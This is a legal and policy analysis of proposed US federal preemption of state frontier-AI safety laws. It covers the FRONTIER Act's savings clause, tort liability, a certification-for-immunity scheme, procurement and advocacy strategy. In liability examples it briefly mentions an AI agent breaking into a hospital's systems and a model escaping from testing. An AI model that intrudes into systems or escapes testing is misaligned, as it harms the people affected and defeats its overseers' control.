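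The line between developing and deploying a model would have been hard to draw. A state law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably have survived preemption, but the Future of Privacy Forum points out that a law requiring changes to a model's training or testing before release would have been harder to classify.

Seven weeks later the same two members introduced the FRONTIER Act. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees on 23 July. The preemption clause in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced and before the revisions that Trahan released on 19 November, has no end date. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three subjects:

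- what developers disclose about catastrophic risks,
- outside audits and verification of how they manage those risks, and
- reports of safety and security incidents to government bodies.

The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the clause's targets. The clause's text is less clear, because California could argue that SB 53, in force since January 2026, imposes nothing "new". A developer would cite the summary and the clause's ban on states *enforcing* such laws as well as adopting them.

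In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), citing Reuters, reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a draft would require developers to design products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. Under the draft, the government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the company could challenge that decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws, but the negotiators had published no text when Stan wrote in September.

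| Proposal | State laws it would override | Floor or ceiling | Negligence and product liability | Consumer protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium (rejected) | Most laws regulating AI, for ten years at first | Ceiling, with no federal duties underneath | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| AI LEAD Act | None that are stronger | Floor | Survive | Survive |
| June 2026 draft | Laws on developing models, for three years | Ceiling on development | Probably survive | Probably survive |
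| FRONTIER Act, July text | New duties in three subjects, with no end date | Ceiling in those subjects | Mostly survive | Probably survive |
| Senate draft | State AI laws, extent unpublished | Ceiling, as reported | Depends on the text | Depends on the text |

### Would injury claims survive the FRONTIER Act?

The bill's savings clause protects "generally applicable" state laws that do not target AI developers. It doesn't name negligence or product liability, but both are among the most general kinds of law. In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws* (2025), Bullock finds very little agreement among experts on what the phrase would cover, and expects courts to disagree too. Negligence is an easier case than the statutes he finds difficult, such as Tennessee's ELVIS Act, which doesn't single out AI but which legislators passed because AI could copy singers' voices.

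A developer could still argue that the bill preempts some damages awards. The bill preempts any "other requirement" as well as statutes, and after *Riegel* a court may treat a damages award as a requirement. If a victim argued that a careful company would have hired an outside auditor, the developer would reply that a verdict for the victim imposes a duty about auditing, one of the three forbidden subjects. The victim should usually win that argument because of the savings clause.

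Failure-to-warn claims are more exposed to preemption because a verdict makes the developer liable for not telling people something, and what a developer tells the public about catastrophic risk is one of the three subjects. A claim that a chatbot lacked an age check involves none of the three.

The savings clause has another weakness. It begins "Nothing in this section", so it limits only the preemption section and does not prevent conflict preemption under the rest of the Act. If the Commerce Department wrote safety framework rules that deliberately let developers choose between two safeguards, a company could cite *Geier* to argue that a jury must not hold it liable for choosing the cheaper one. Congress could close this gap by replacing "section" with "Act" and explicitly mentioning damages claims.

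The bill mentions consumer protection law by name only where it lets states regulate the companies and people who use AI systems. But a general ban on deception doesn't target developers, so Florida could still sue the developer that advertised a test on every model and then skipped one from June through August. California would lose its separate claim under SB 53 that the developer had broken its own framework.

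The federal replacement would be tougher in some ways. The FRONTIER Act would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so skipping a required test for those 92 days could cost a developer up to $92 million, while SB 53 allows $1 million per violation. State attorneys general who opt in could seek the federal penalties themselves, so enforcement would not depend entirely on the president. The largest developers would also have to let licensed outside bodies judge whether their safeguards are adequate. None of the state laws requires an auditor to judge adequacy.

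The bill would also let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use if the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, a power no state has. An emergency order would last 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days and could be renewed. A president or agency could restrict a frontier model on those grounds only through this process, so they could not use older statutes to do it.

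But much of the federal scheme would depend on regulations. A new under secretary of commerce, appointed by the secretary, would set the minimum contents of safety frameworks and could raise the thresholds that decide which companies the Act covers. Raising them would not narrow the preemption clause, which protects developers of AI models of any size. An administration that disliked the Act could therefore use notice-and-comment rulemaking to release a company from its federal duties without ending its protection from state ones.

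### One national rule or fifty

Supporters of preemption mostly cite cost. The Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte quotes Representative Scott Peters, a Democrat, in favour of uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork". In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, a Cato Institute response to a framework from Senator Maria Cantwell, Londono (2026) calls the patchwork that developed around earlier digital technologies "costly, confusing, and self-defeating".

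The argument that differing state laws burden companies is stronger for AI law generally than for frontier safety. The executive order cites the burden on start-ups, but the three state frontier laws put their full duties only on large developers, which can manage different reporting deadlines in different states. Compliance costs would grow if twenty more states passed laws that differed more widely.

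A better argument for a national rule is that states can't regulate frontier AI well. State emergency offices don't have classified intelligence or many people who can evaluate a model, and a dangerous release affects people in every state, including those whose legislatures had no say. This is a reason to give the federal government something like the FRONTIER Act's emergency powers, but it doesn't show that Congress must also stop California from requiring incident reports.

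Brad Carson, who leads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, criticized the June draft, telling Roll Call that it turned "the current floor on state AI legislation" into a federal ceiling. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI argued that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts". The FRONTIER Act does much better by that test than the moratorium, which offered no protection. Rep. Lori Trahan's office reports that Public Knowledge, a consumer group, now backs the bill because its preemption is narrower. Americans for Responsible Innovation still objects, in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, that whistleblowers would have no channel for reporting violations.

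The audit research group AVERI asks Congress to leave state laws in force until the federal replacements are ready, in a statement included in *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. The bill gives the Commerce Department 180 days to write three sets of rules, and agencies usually need much longer. If preemption applied at once, developers could have weaker duties than they do now until the rules were finished.

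States also correct mistakes in their laws faster than Congress does. OpenAI has asked California to extend SB 53 to models in testing, but under the FRONTIER Act's July text the state couldn't make that change, because only Congress could legislate on incident reporting. *The Law of Preemption* (2020), a manual from the National Association of Attorneys General, presents preemption as a choice about who enforces the law as well as who writes it. A president could tell the Justice Department not to enforce the federal statute, so the opt-in that lets state attorneys general enforce it is probably the bill's most important protection, and negotiators could easily trade it away.

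### The new Congress

The AI LEAD Act and the other pending bills lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes them first. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, writes that Democrats are set to hold both chambers from January. Smith expects the midterms to leave the patchwork of state laws in place, though they may bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. Republicans will lose their committee chairs, including the Senate Commerce chair, which Cruz has used to control when the committee takes up AI bills.

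A moratorium on state laws without federal duties now looks very unlikely, because it got only one vote in a Republican Senate. A preemptive statute that includes federal duties remains possible. Trump wants preemption and can veto a bill without it, while Democrats want duties that bind the companies. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so neither party can pass the statute alone. Klobuchar has already said that a deal must require developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models.

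## What durability implies for advocacy

Groups that campaign for safer frontier AI have small staffs and get few chances to change a bill, so they have to choose which legal goals to pursue. They could defend general tort law, seek a federal statute, offer developers protection from lawsuits in return for certified safety practice, or try to make voluntary standards binding. But a federal statute will probably displace some state law, and protection from lawsuits takes away injured people's existing right to sue.

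### Keeping tort law in place

Weil, Arnold and colleagues (2025) at the Institute for Law & AI made the case for tort law to a working group that Governor Newsom had asked for advice on frontier AI. Their paper, *LawAI's comments on the Draft Report*, argues that liability is a good fit for a field where experts disagree about the danger. A regulation makes companies pay for precautions up front, so legislators first have to agree that the risk is real and know which precautions work. Liability costs a company little unless the harm happens or the company expects it to. Legislators who think AI catastrophes are science fiction can therefore accept the same liability rule as those who fear them.

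Weil and Arnold compare liability to a carbon tax. A government can tax carbon because it can measure emissions. Nobody can measure the risk of an AI model well enough to tax it in advance, but after an accident it will usually be possible to trace the harm to a particular system. This is probably true when an agent causes damage by itself, but less so when an attacker used several companies' models. Weil and Arnold accept that litigation can become excessive, but they expect this mostly in fields like healthcare, where patients often come to harm even when doctors are careful, whereas an AI disaster would be rare and obvious.

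In practice, defending tort law mostly means getting a short savings clause into a bill that someone else is sponsoring. The FRONTIER Act's savings clause would protect injury claims better if it covered the whole Act and mentioned damages. Senator Blackburn's draft already comes closer to that. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that the draft would let states pass more protective laws, and that its general savings clause may leave much room for ordinary state law. A savings clause needs no agency or budget. Its supporters also benefit from congressional deadlock, because existing law survives whenever a preemption bill fails.

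Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has floated a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. Passing it would take a majority in both chambers, which a purely defensive campaign does not need.

Tort law may already influence decisions about releases. In *The Many AI Guardrails We Already Have and the Best Way Forward*, Steidler argues that a public release of Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding software flaws, would have brought lawsuits that might have destroyed the company. Anthropic initially gave access only to selected organisations, but Steidler offers no evidence that it did so for fear of lawsuits. He probably also overstates the threat, because businesses hit by a wave of hacking would have lost mainly money, and the economic loss rule often blocks negligence claims for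 purely financial losses. A campaign that only protected tort law would leave this gap open.

### Accepting some preemption for a federal statute

A federal statute could require a test or stop a release before anyone gets hurt. Advocates have to decide how much state law to give up in exchange, and the events of summer 2026 suggest they shouldn't accept the first offer.

In June Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the Obernolte–Trahan draft traded away child safety, civil rights and consumer protection laws "for nothing in return", according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. By July the sponsors had narrowed the preemption substantially. Their FRONTIER Act, published by the U.S. House of Representatives, expressly lets states keep laws that protect minors from AI, including rules on age checks and parental controls. Charlie Bullock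 of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", in a statement collected by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, though he thought passing it would be a "heavy lift". But the July preemption has no end date, whereas the June version would have ended after three years, as Roll Call reported.

Two of the bill's less noticed provisions would also matter a great deal after an accident. The first covers the licensed verifiers that would judge the largest developers' safeguards. If a model caused a catastrophe, the July text would make the verifier that had assessed it immune from almost every lawsuit. The only exception is for people killed or seriously injured through the verifier's wilful misconduct, which they or their families would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Someone who lost only property, such as the owner of a destroyed power station,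 would have no claim against the verifier. A verifier that followed the Commerce Department's rules could not be guilty of wilful misconduct.

Congress took the definition of wilful misconduct from a statute that shields the makers of vaccines and other products used in health emergencies. The immunity has a decent rationale, since few firms would examine frontier models if one mistake could bankrupt them. But it would also remove a claim against careless auditors that ordinary negligence law probably allows, though the developer would stay liable.

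The other provision limits the state attorneys general who opt in to enforcing the federal law. Under the part of the bill on outside verification, a state's case stops if the US attorney general sues over the same violations, and it resumes only if the federal case ends without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could therefore halt a strong state case by filing a weak federal one. This undermines state enforcement, the bill's main safeguard against a president who doesn't want to enforce the law.

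Advocates could reasonably ask for state cases to continue in parallel. They could also back AVERI's request that preemption wait for the federal rules, and ask that preemption end if the department repeals those rules or stops enforcing them. The Commerce Department's refusal to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule shows this is a realistic worry. California's and New York's frontier laws already have a similar provision, which restores the state's incident reporting duty if an approved federal standard stops being equivalent.

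Targeted News Service reports that Trahan has promised the full text of an updated version, so some of these details may already have changed. The Senate draft that Stan described contains a federal duty of care, which could help injured people or replace their existing state claims, depending on whether it comes with a right to sue and a savings clause.

### Trading liability for certification

Dean Ball, the policy analyst who called tort liability "ambient", has proposed giving some of it up. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a voluntary scheme that a state or Congress could create:

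1. A government commission licenses private bodies that write safety standards for AI developers.
2. A developer that wants to join chooses one of these bodies, which audits it every year.
3. While the developer holds a certificate, nobody can sue it in tort for harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
4. The developer loses this protection if it behaves recklessly or deceitfully or is grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws the certificate.
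5. The commission can revoke the licence of a private body that does its job badly. Every developer that body certified then loses its protection.

The last rule is meant to stop developers from choosing the most lenient body. If one careless company causes a disaster, its competitors under the same body lose their protection too.

Ball objects that under tort law, judges and juries with no expertise would write the first rules for AI, in whatever order lawsuits arrived. He also points out that tort law is expensive, with only about half of what defendants pay reaching victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal vaccine compensation programme. Plaintiffs tend to sue whoever has the most money. Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up sold in 2025, ran partly on Anthropic's technology, so anyone it harmed would have had a strong reason to sue Anthropic, however little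 Anthropic had to do with the accident.

He mainly argues that AI is a platform, like electricity or the telephone, and a fraud victim can't sue the phone company. Courts ask whether a company could have foreseen a harm, and people can use general intelligence for almost anything, so a developer could in a sense foresee every crime.

The comparison with telephones is weaker than it looks because a phone company doesn't compose what the caller says, whereas a developer trains its model to answer some requests and refuse others. Ball himself notes that platform industries are among the most heavily regulated in America. This supports giving companies immunity in return for strict rules, but the private bodies he proposes would face few rules about how to do their work.

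The trade would affect some victims much more than others. Vandana Joshi, who is suing OpenAI over the Florida shooting, alleges that a user misused ChatGPT, so she would lose her negligence claim unless she could prove something like gross negligence. The hospital group whose system an agent broke into would keep whatever claim it has, because Ball accepts that a developer should be liable when its model escapes from testing and harms people.

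Weil and Arnold argue that safe harbours of this kind are risky while nobody knows how large the dangers are or which precautions work. Their objection is general, but it applies to Ball's safe harbour. A protected company has much less reason to do anything the standard does not require. Suppose the $2 million safeguard that would reduce expected losses by $10 million guards against misuse, and the certifying body's standards don't mention it. A certified developer saves $2 million by leaving it out, and other people bear the losses. Leaving out one optional safeguard would rarely count as gross negligence.

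The standards also can't be very demanding, because the scheme is voluntary. A developer will join only if the protection is worth more to it than the cost of complying. The judgment-proof company with $20 billion in assets expected to pay only $0.2 billion for a risk that cost society $5 billion, so protection from that liability is worth about $0.2 billion to it. It would not accept a standard that made it buy the $1 billion safeguard. Like tort law, Ball's scheme is weakest against the largest disasters.

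Advocates would also be giving up a duty that judges have applied for more than a century in return for one that depends on a new commission. In Ball's federal version, some commissioners would be agency heads whom the president can probably dismiss. The commission might hesitate to revoke a licence if doing so exposed several of the country's largest companies to lawsuits on the same day. A later legislature could also abolish the audits but keep the immunity, so anyone who supports the trade should insist on a clause that ends both together.

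So far legislators have been more interested in certification than in immunity. A California bill along these lines, SB 813, did not fully advance in 2025, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). Its main backer was Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification and where Ball was a fellow when he published his paper. Fathom has since welcomed a Connecticut bill, passed by both chambers, that lets AI companies volunteer to have their products verified. In Washington, Senator Cynthia Lummis proposed a less demanding bargain, the RISE Act. Developers would get immunity for publishing a model card and key design details, but only where licensed professionals such as doctors and lawyers use the product (PYMNTS).

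The FRONTIER Act includes outside verification without giving developers any immunity, and Fathom's chief executive praised it. Advocates may therefore be able to get certification without giving up tort liability.

### How a voluntary cybersecurity standard became binding

Voluntary standards sometimes become mandatory without a new statute. *How AI's Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Liu 2026), an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, compares a standard that became mandatory this way with one that didn't.

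In February 2013 President Barack Obama signed Executive Order 13636, which directed NIST to write a cybersecurity framework for the operators of critical infrastructure. NIST published the voluntary framework a year later. The Cybersecurity Enhancement Act of 2014 gave NIST a formal role in maintaining the framework but kept it voluntary.

The pressure to use the framework came from inside the government. A federal statute on information security already required each agency to have its security evaluated every year, usually by its inspector general, an internal watchdog. In 2016 the White House budget office and the Department of Homeland Security reorganised the audit questions under the framework's five functions. This required no new staff or legislation. The auditors had been using the new structure for a year when Trump's Executive Order 13800, in May 2017, told agencies to use the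 framework and gave them 90 days to report how they were managing their risks. According to Liu, agencies that performed badly risked cuts to their technology budgets.

Contractors then had to meet related requirements, and Liu writes that other companies began to treat the framework as their default. She doesn't measure how much of this was due to government contracts, and companies also had many data breaches to worry about. Ohio, Iowa, Connecticut, Utah and other states later passed safe harbour laws, which give a company sued over a data breach a defence if it can show that its security programme followed a recognised standard such as NIST's.

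The result is less binding than "hard law" suggests. The duty on agencies rests partly on an executive order, which a president can revoke, although the yearly evaluations are required by statute. The state laws are durable, but they protect companies that follow the framework, and a private company that ignores it generally breaks no law. The safe harbours resemble Ball's trade on a smaller scale, since they cover one kind of claim and the company must prove that it met the standard.

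### A privacy bill that never became law

The Obama administration tried something similar for privacy. In 2012 the White House published a Consumer Privacy Bill of Rights with seven principles, including control, transparency and security. It asked companies and consumer groups to agree on voluntary codes of conduct, and Obama promised to work with Congress to put the principles into law.

In 2015 the administration released a draft statute that would have had the FTC enforce the principles and given a safe harbour to companies that followed an approved code. Industry groups said the draft would hold back innovation. Privacy advocates said it was full of loopholes and would override stronger state laws. No member of Congress sponsored the draft, so it was never introduced.

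Liu attributes the different outcomes to what the government controlled. It could audit its own agencies and set their budgets, but it wasn't Facebook's customer and didn't fund Google's technology. So the privacy principles needed a statute, and the bill stalled.

Advocates who opposed the 2015 draft may have been right, though, because a preemptive federal law might have prevented California from passing its own privacy statute in 2018. Consumers can be better off with no federal law than with a weak one if some states are willing to act.

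### Whether government purchasing could do the same for AI

Liu thinks AI looks more like cybersecurity than privacy, because the federal government buys a lot of AI and companies value having it as a customer for their reputations. She considers Executive Order 14409 a reasonable first stage that should lead to enforceable rules.

An agency could require any developer it buys from to follow its published safety framework and report serious incidents to the agency. This would turn a voluntary promise into a contract term and make the False Claims Act, which dates from the Civil War, apply. Under that law, a contractor that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss plus penalties. Insiders can sue on the government's behalf and keep a share of the money recovered, so an engineer who knew that the company had skipped a promised test would have a strong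 reason to report it.

The government's bargaining power is limited. In 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI worth up to $200 million each. That maximum is about 1.2 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone. A developer could give up such a contract if the conditions were expensive, unless it cared a great deal about the reputational value that Liu describes.

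A bigger problem is that the buyer chooses the conditions. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could endanger military systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one on 25 September. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), from the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, explains that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August, a federal court in California had found a parallel designation, under a different law, to be unconstitutional retaliation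 for Anthropic's speech. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

The government has a serious argument, since no army wants a supplier that can change its equipment during a war. But other developers will have noticed what happened to a company that insisted on a safety condition. Purchasing will probably work best for safeguards the buyer wants for itself, such as the protection against hacking that the cybersecurity framework provided, but it is a poor way to limit what the government does with AI.

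Federal contracts can also weaken duties that already exist, because SB 53 gives way when it strictly conflicts with one.

State purchasing avoids some of these problems. The FRONTIER Act would let states keep making rules for the AI their own governments buy and use. A state legislature could write safety conditions for its suppliers into a statute, which no governor could repeal alone. Each state buys much less than the federal government, so several large states would have to adopt similar terms to influence a developer.

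### Lasting rules and specific rules

Negligence law has lasted partly because it is vague. The "reasonable care" standard applied to barges in 1947 and applies to chatbots now, without needing amendment. But a developer can't tell from it which tests to run, and courts usually decide whether care was reasonable only after someone is hurt.

A specific rule can require a test before release, but it goes out of date. The 10^26 threshold is an example. Suppose engineers find ways to cut the computing needed for a given level of capability by three-quarters in a year. A model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today is covered, but an equally capable and equally dangerous model next year would take 5 × 10^25 and fall outside the law. In the institute's comments on thresholds, Arnold and Sarah Bernardo expect this drift by default and want laws to name somebody competent to make updates. Under the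 FRONTIER Act's July text, the under secretary of commerce could only raise the computing threshold, so covering smaller models that had become dangerous would take another act of Congress.

Ball would solve the problem by regulating companies instead of models, because companies change more slowly than their products. The revenue tests in the state laws partly take this approach, but they apply only to companies that have trained a model above the threshold.

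If an agency can update a rule, a hostile administration can use that power to weaken it. Arnold and Bernardo suggest a purpose clause, which states the law's purpose and allows only updates that serve it. For example, the clause could restrict coverage to the most advanced models and those that substantially increase a named risk. It would give a court grounds to strike down an update that made the law ineffective.

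Specific rules also draw more opposition, because companies can calculate what they would cost. New York's legislature dropped its ban on unreasonably risky releases before the ban took effect, and Colorado replaced its AI Act without applying it. A vague duty gives lobbyists fewer specifics to oppose, though companies may try harder to limit it once they start losing large verdicts.

Transparency laws and liability work better together. Weil and Arnold doubt that transparency alone changes much, noting that decades of clear climate science did not make fossil fuel companies cut their emissions. But a law that makes developers keep and publish test results gives an injured person evidence of what the developer knew, which plaintiffs like Joshi have had to piece together from press reports. It also gives developers a reason to act on those results if they expect a jury to read them.

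Whistleblower protection helps in the same way. Bullock and Arnold warn against protecting only employees who report a breach of company policy, because that would give companies a reason to keep their policies weak. They would protect anyone who reports what they reasonably believe is a substantial danger to the public, whether or not it breaks a rule.

### The case against making AI rules durable

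All of this assumes that durable AI rules are good, but Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that they usually aren't. Dickinson traces a pattern from the printing press to ChatGPT in which people admire a new technology, then fear it, then pass laws against it. In this account, legislators can't know how the technology will develop, so they write rules for its early form. Large companies have the most to gain from shaping those rules, and smaller rivals struggle to comply. Agencies then leave the rules in place because changing them is so laborious. Dickinson thinks the general law of tort, contract and crime already covers most of what people worry about.

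The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, one of Dickinson's case studies, shows how long a mistake can last. Congress passed it in 1986, mainly to stop hackers. For decades courts disagreed about whether the act also made it a crime to use a computer with permission but for a forbidden purpose. The Supreme Court didn't settle the question until 2021, when it ruled for a police sergeant who had looked up a licence plate for money.

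Dickinson's warning about capture also applies to the voluntary alternatives, since Mark Zuckerberg reportedly had a role in drafting the White House Accord. The concern about small companies matters less for the frontier laws because their full duties fall only on large developers. Colorado shows that a legislature can sometimes correct a statute quickly.

Existing law may be enough for most of what AI does. But a break-in that injures no one may leave nobody with a claim, and damages are little use after a disaster that a company can't pay for. Frontier safety laws are meant to address these cases. Dickinson accepts that a new technology sometimes calls for legal changes that are "rare, modest, and general", and a short duty to report dangerous incidents arguably fits that description.

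Locking in a mistake also does much more harm with some rules than with others. An unnecessary incident reporting duty gives large companies some extra paperwork. A mistaken preemption clause or grant of immunity stops injured people from suing and states from fixing the problem until the legislature that passed it repeals it. Dickinson's argument is therefore a better reason to reject preemption and safe harbours than to reject reporting duties.

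### Where each view would put the effort

| Expectation | Best use of effort | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller accidents will come before any disaster, and courts will learn from them | Savings clauses, expert help for plaintiffs, and comments on the American Law Institute's AI liability project | The disaster comes first |
| A disaster could come with little warning | A federal statute with testing duties and emergency powers, with preemption that ends if enforcement does | A later administration ignores the statute but keeps the preemption |
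| Juries will set bad standards and delay useful products | Certification, with immunity that ends when the audits do | The standards settle at whatever developers will accept |
| Legislators can't foresee how AI will develop | General law, and opposition to special rules and special immunities alike | Nobody can act before the harm |
| Congress will stay deadlocked | State frontier laws, state purchasing rules, and audits of federal agencies' use of AI against NIST's framework | A later Congress preempts the state laws |

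People who disagree about much else can support a good savings clause. Weil wants one because he thinks tort law should do more. Dickinson's argument that general law is better than anything Congress would write in its place also supports one. Advocates of a federal statute need one in case the agency loses interest in enforcing it. Only people who want to limit liability, as Ball does for misuse, have a reason to leave the clause out.

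Early 2027 will be a good time to ask for changes, because sponsors will have to introduce new text in the new Congress. Changing a clause is much easier at that stage than after the leaders of both parties have agreed on a final version.
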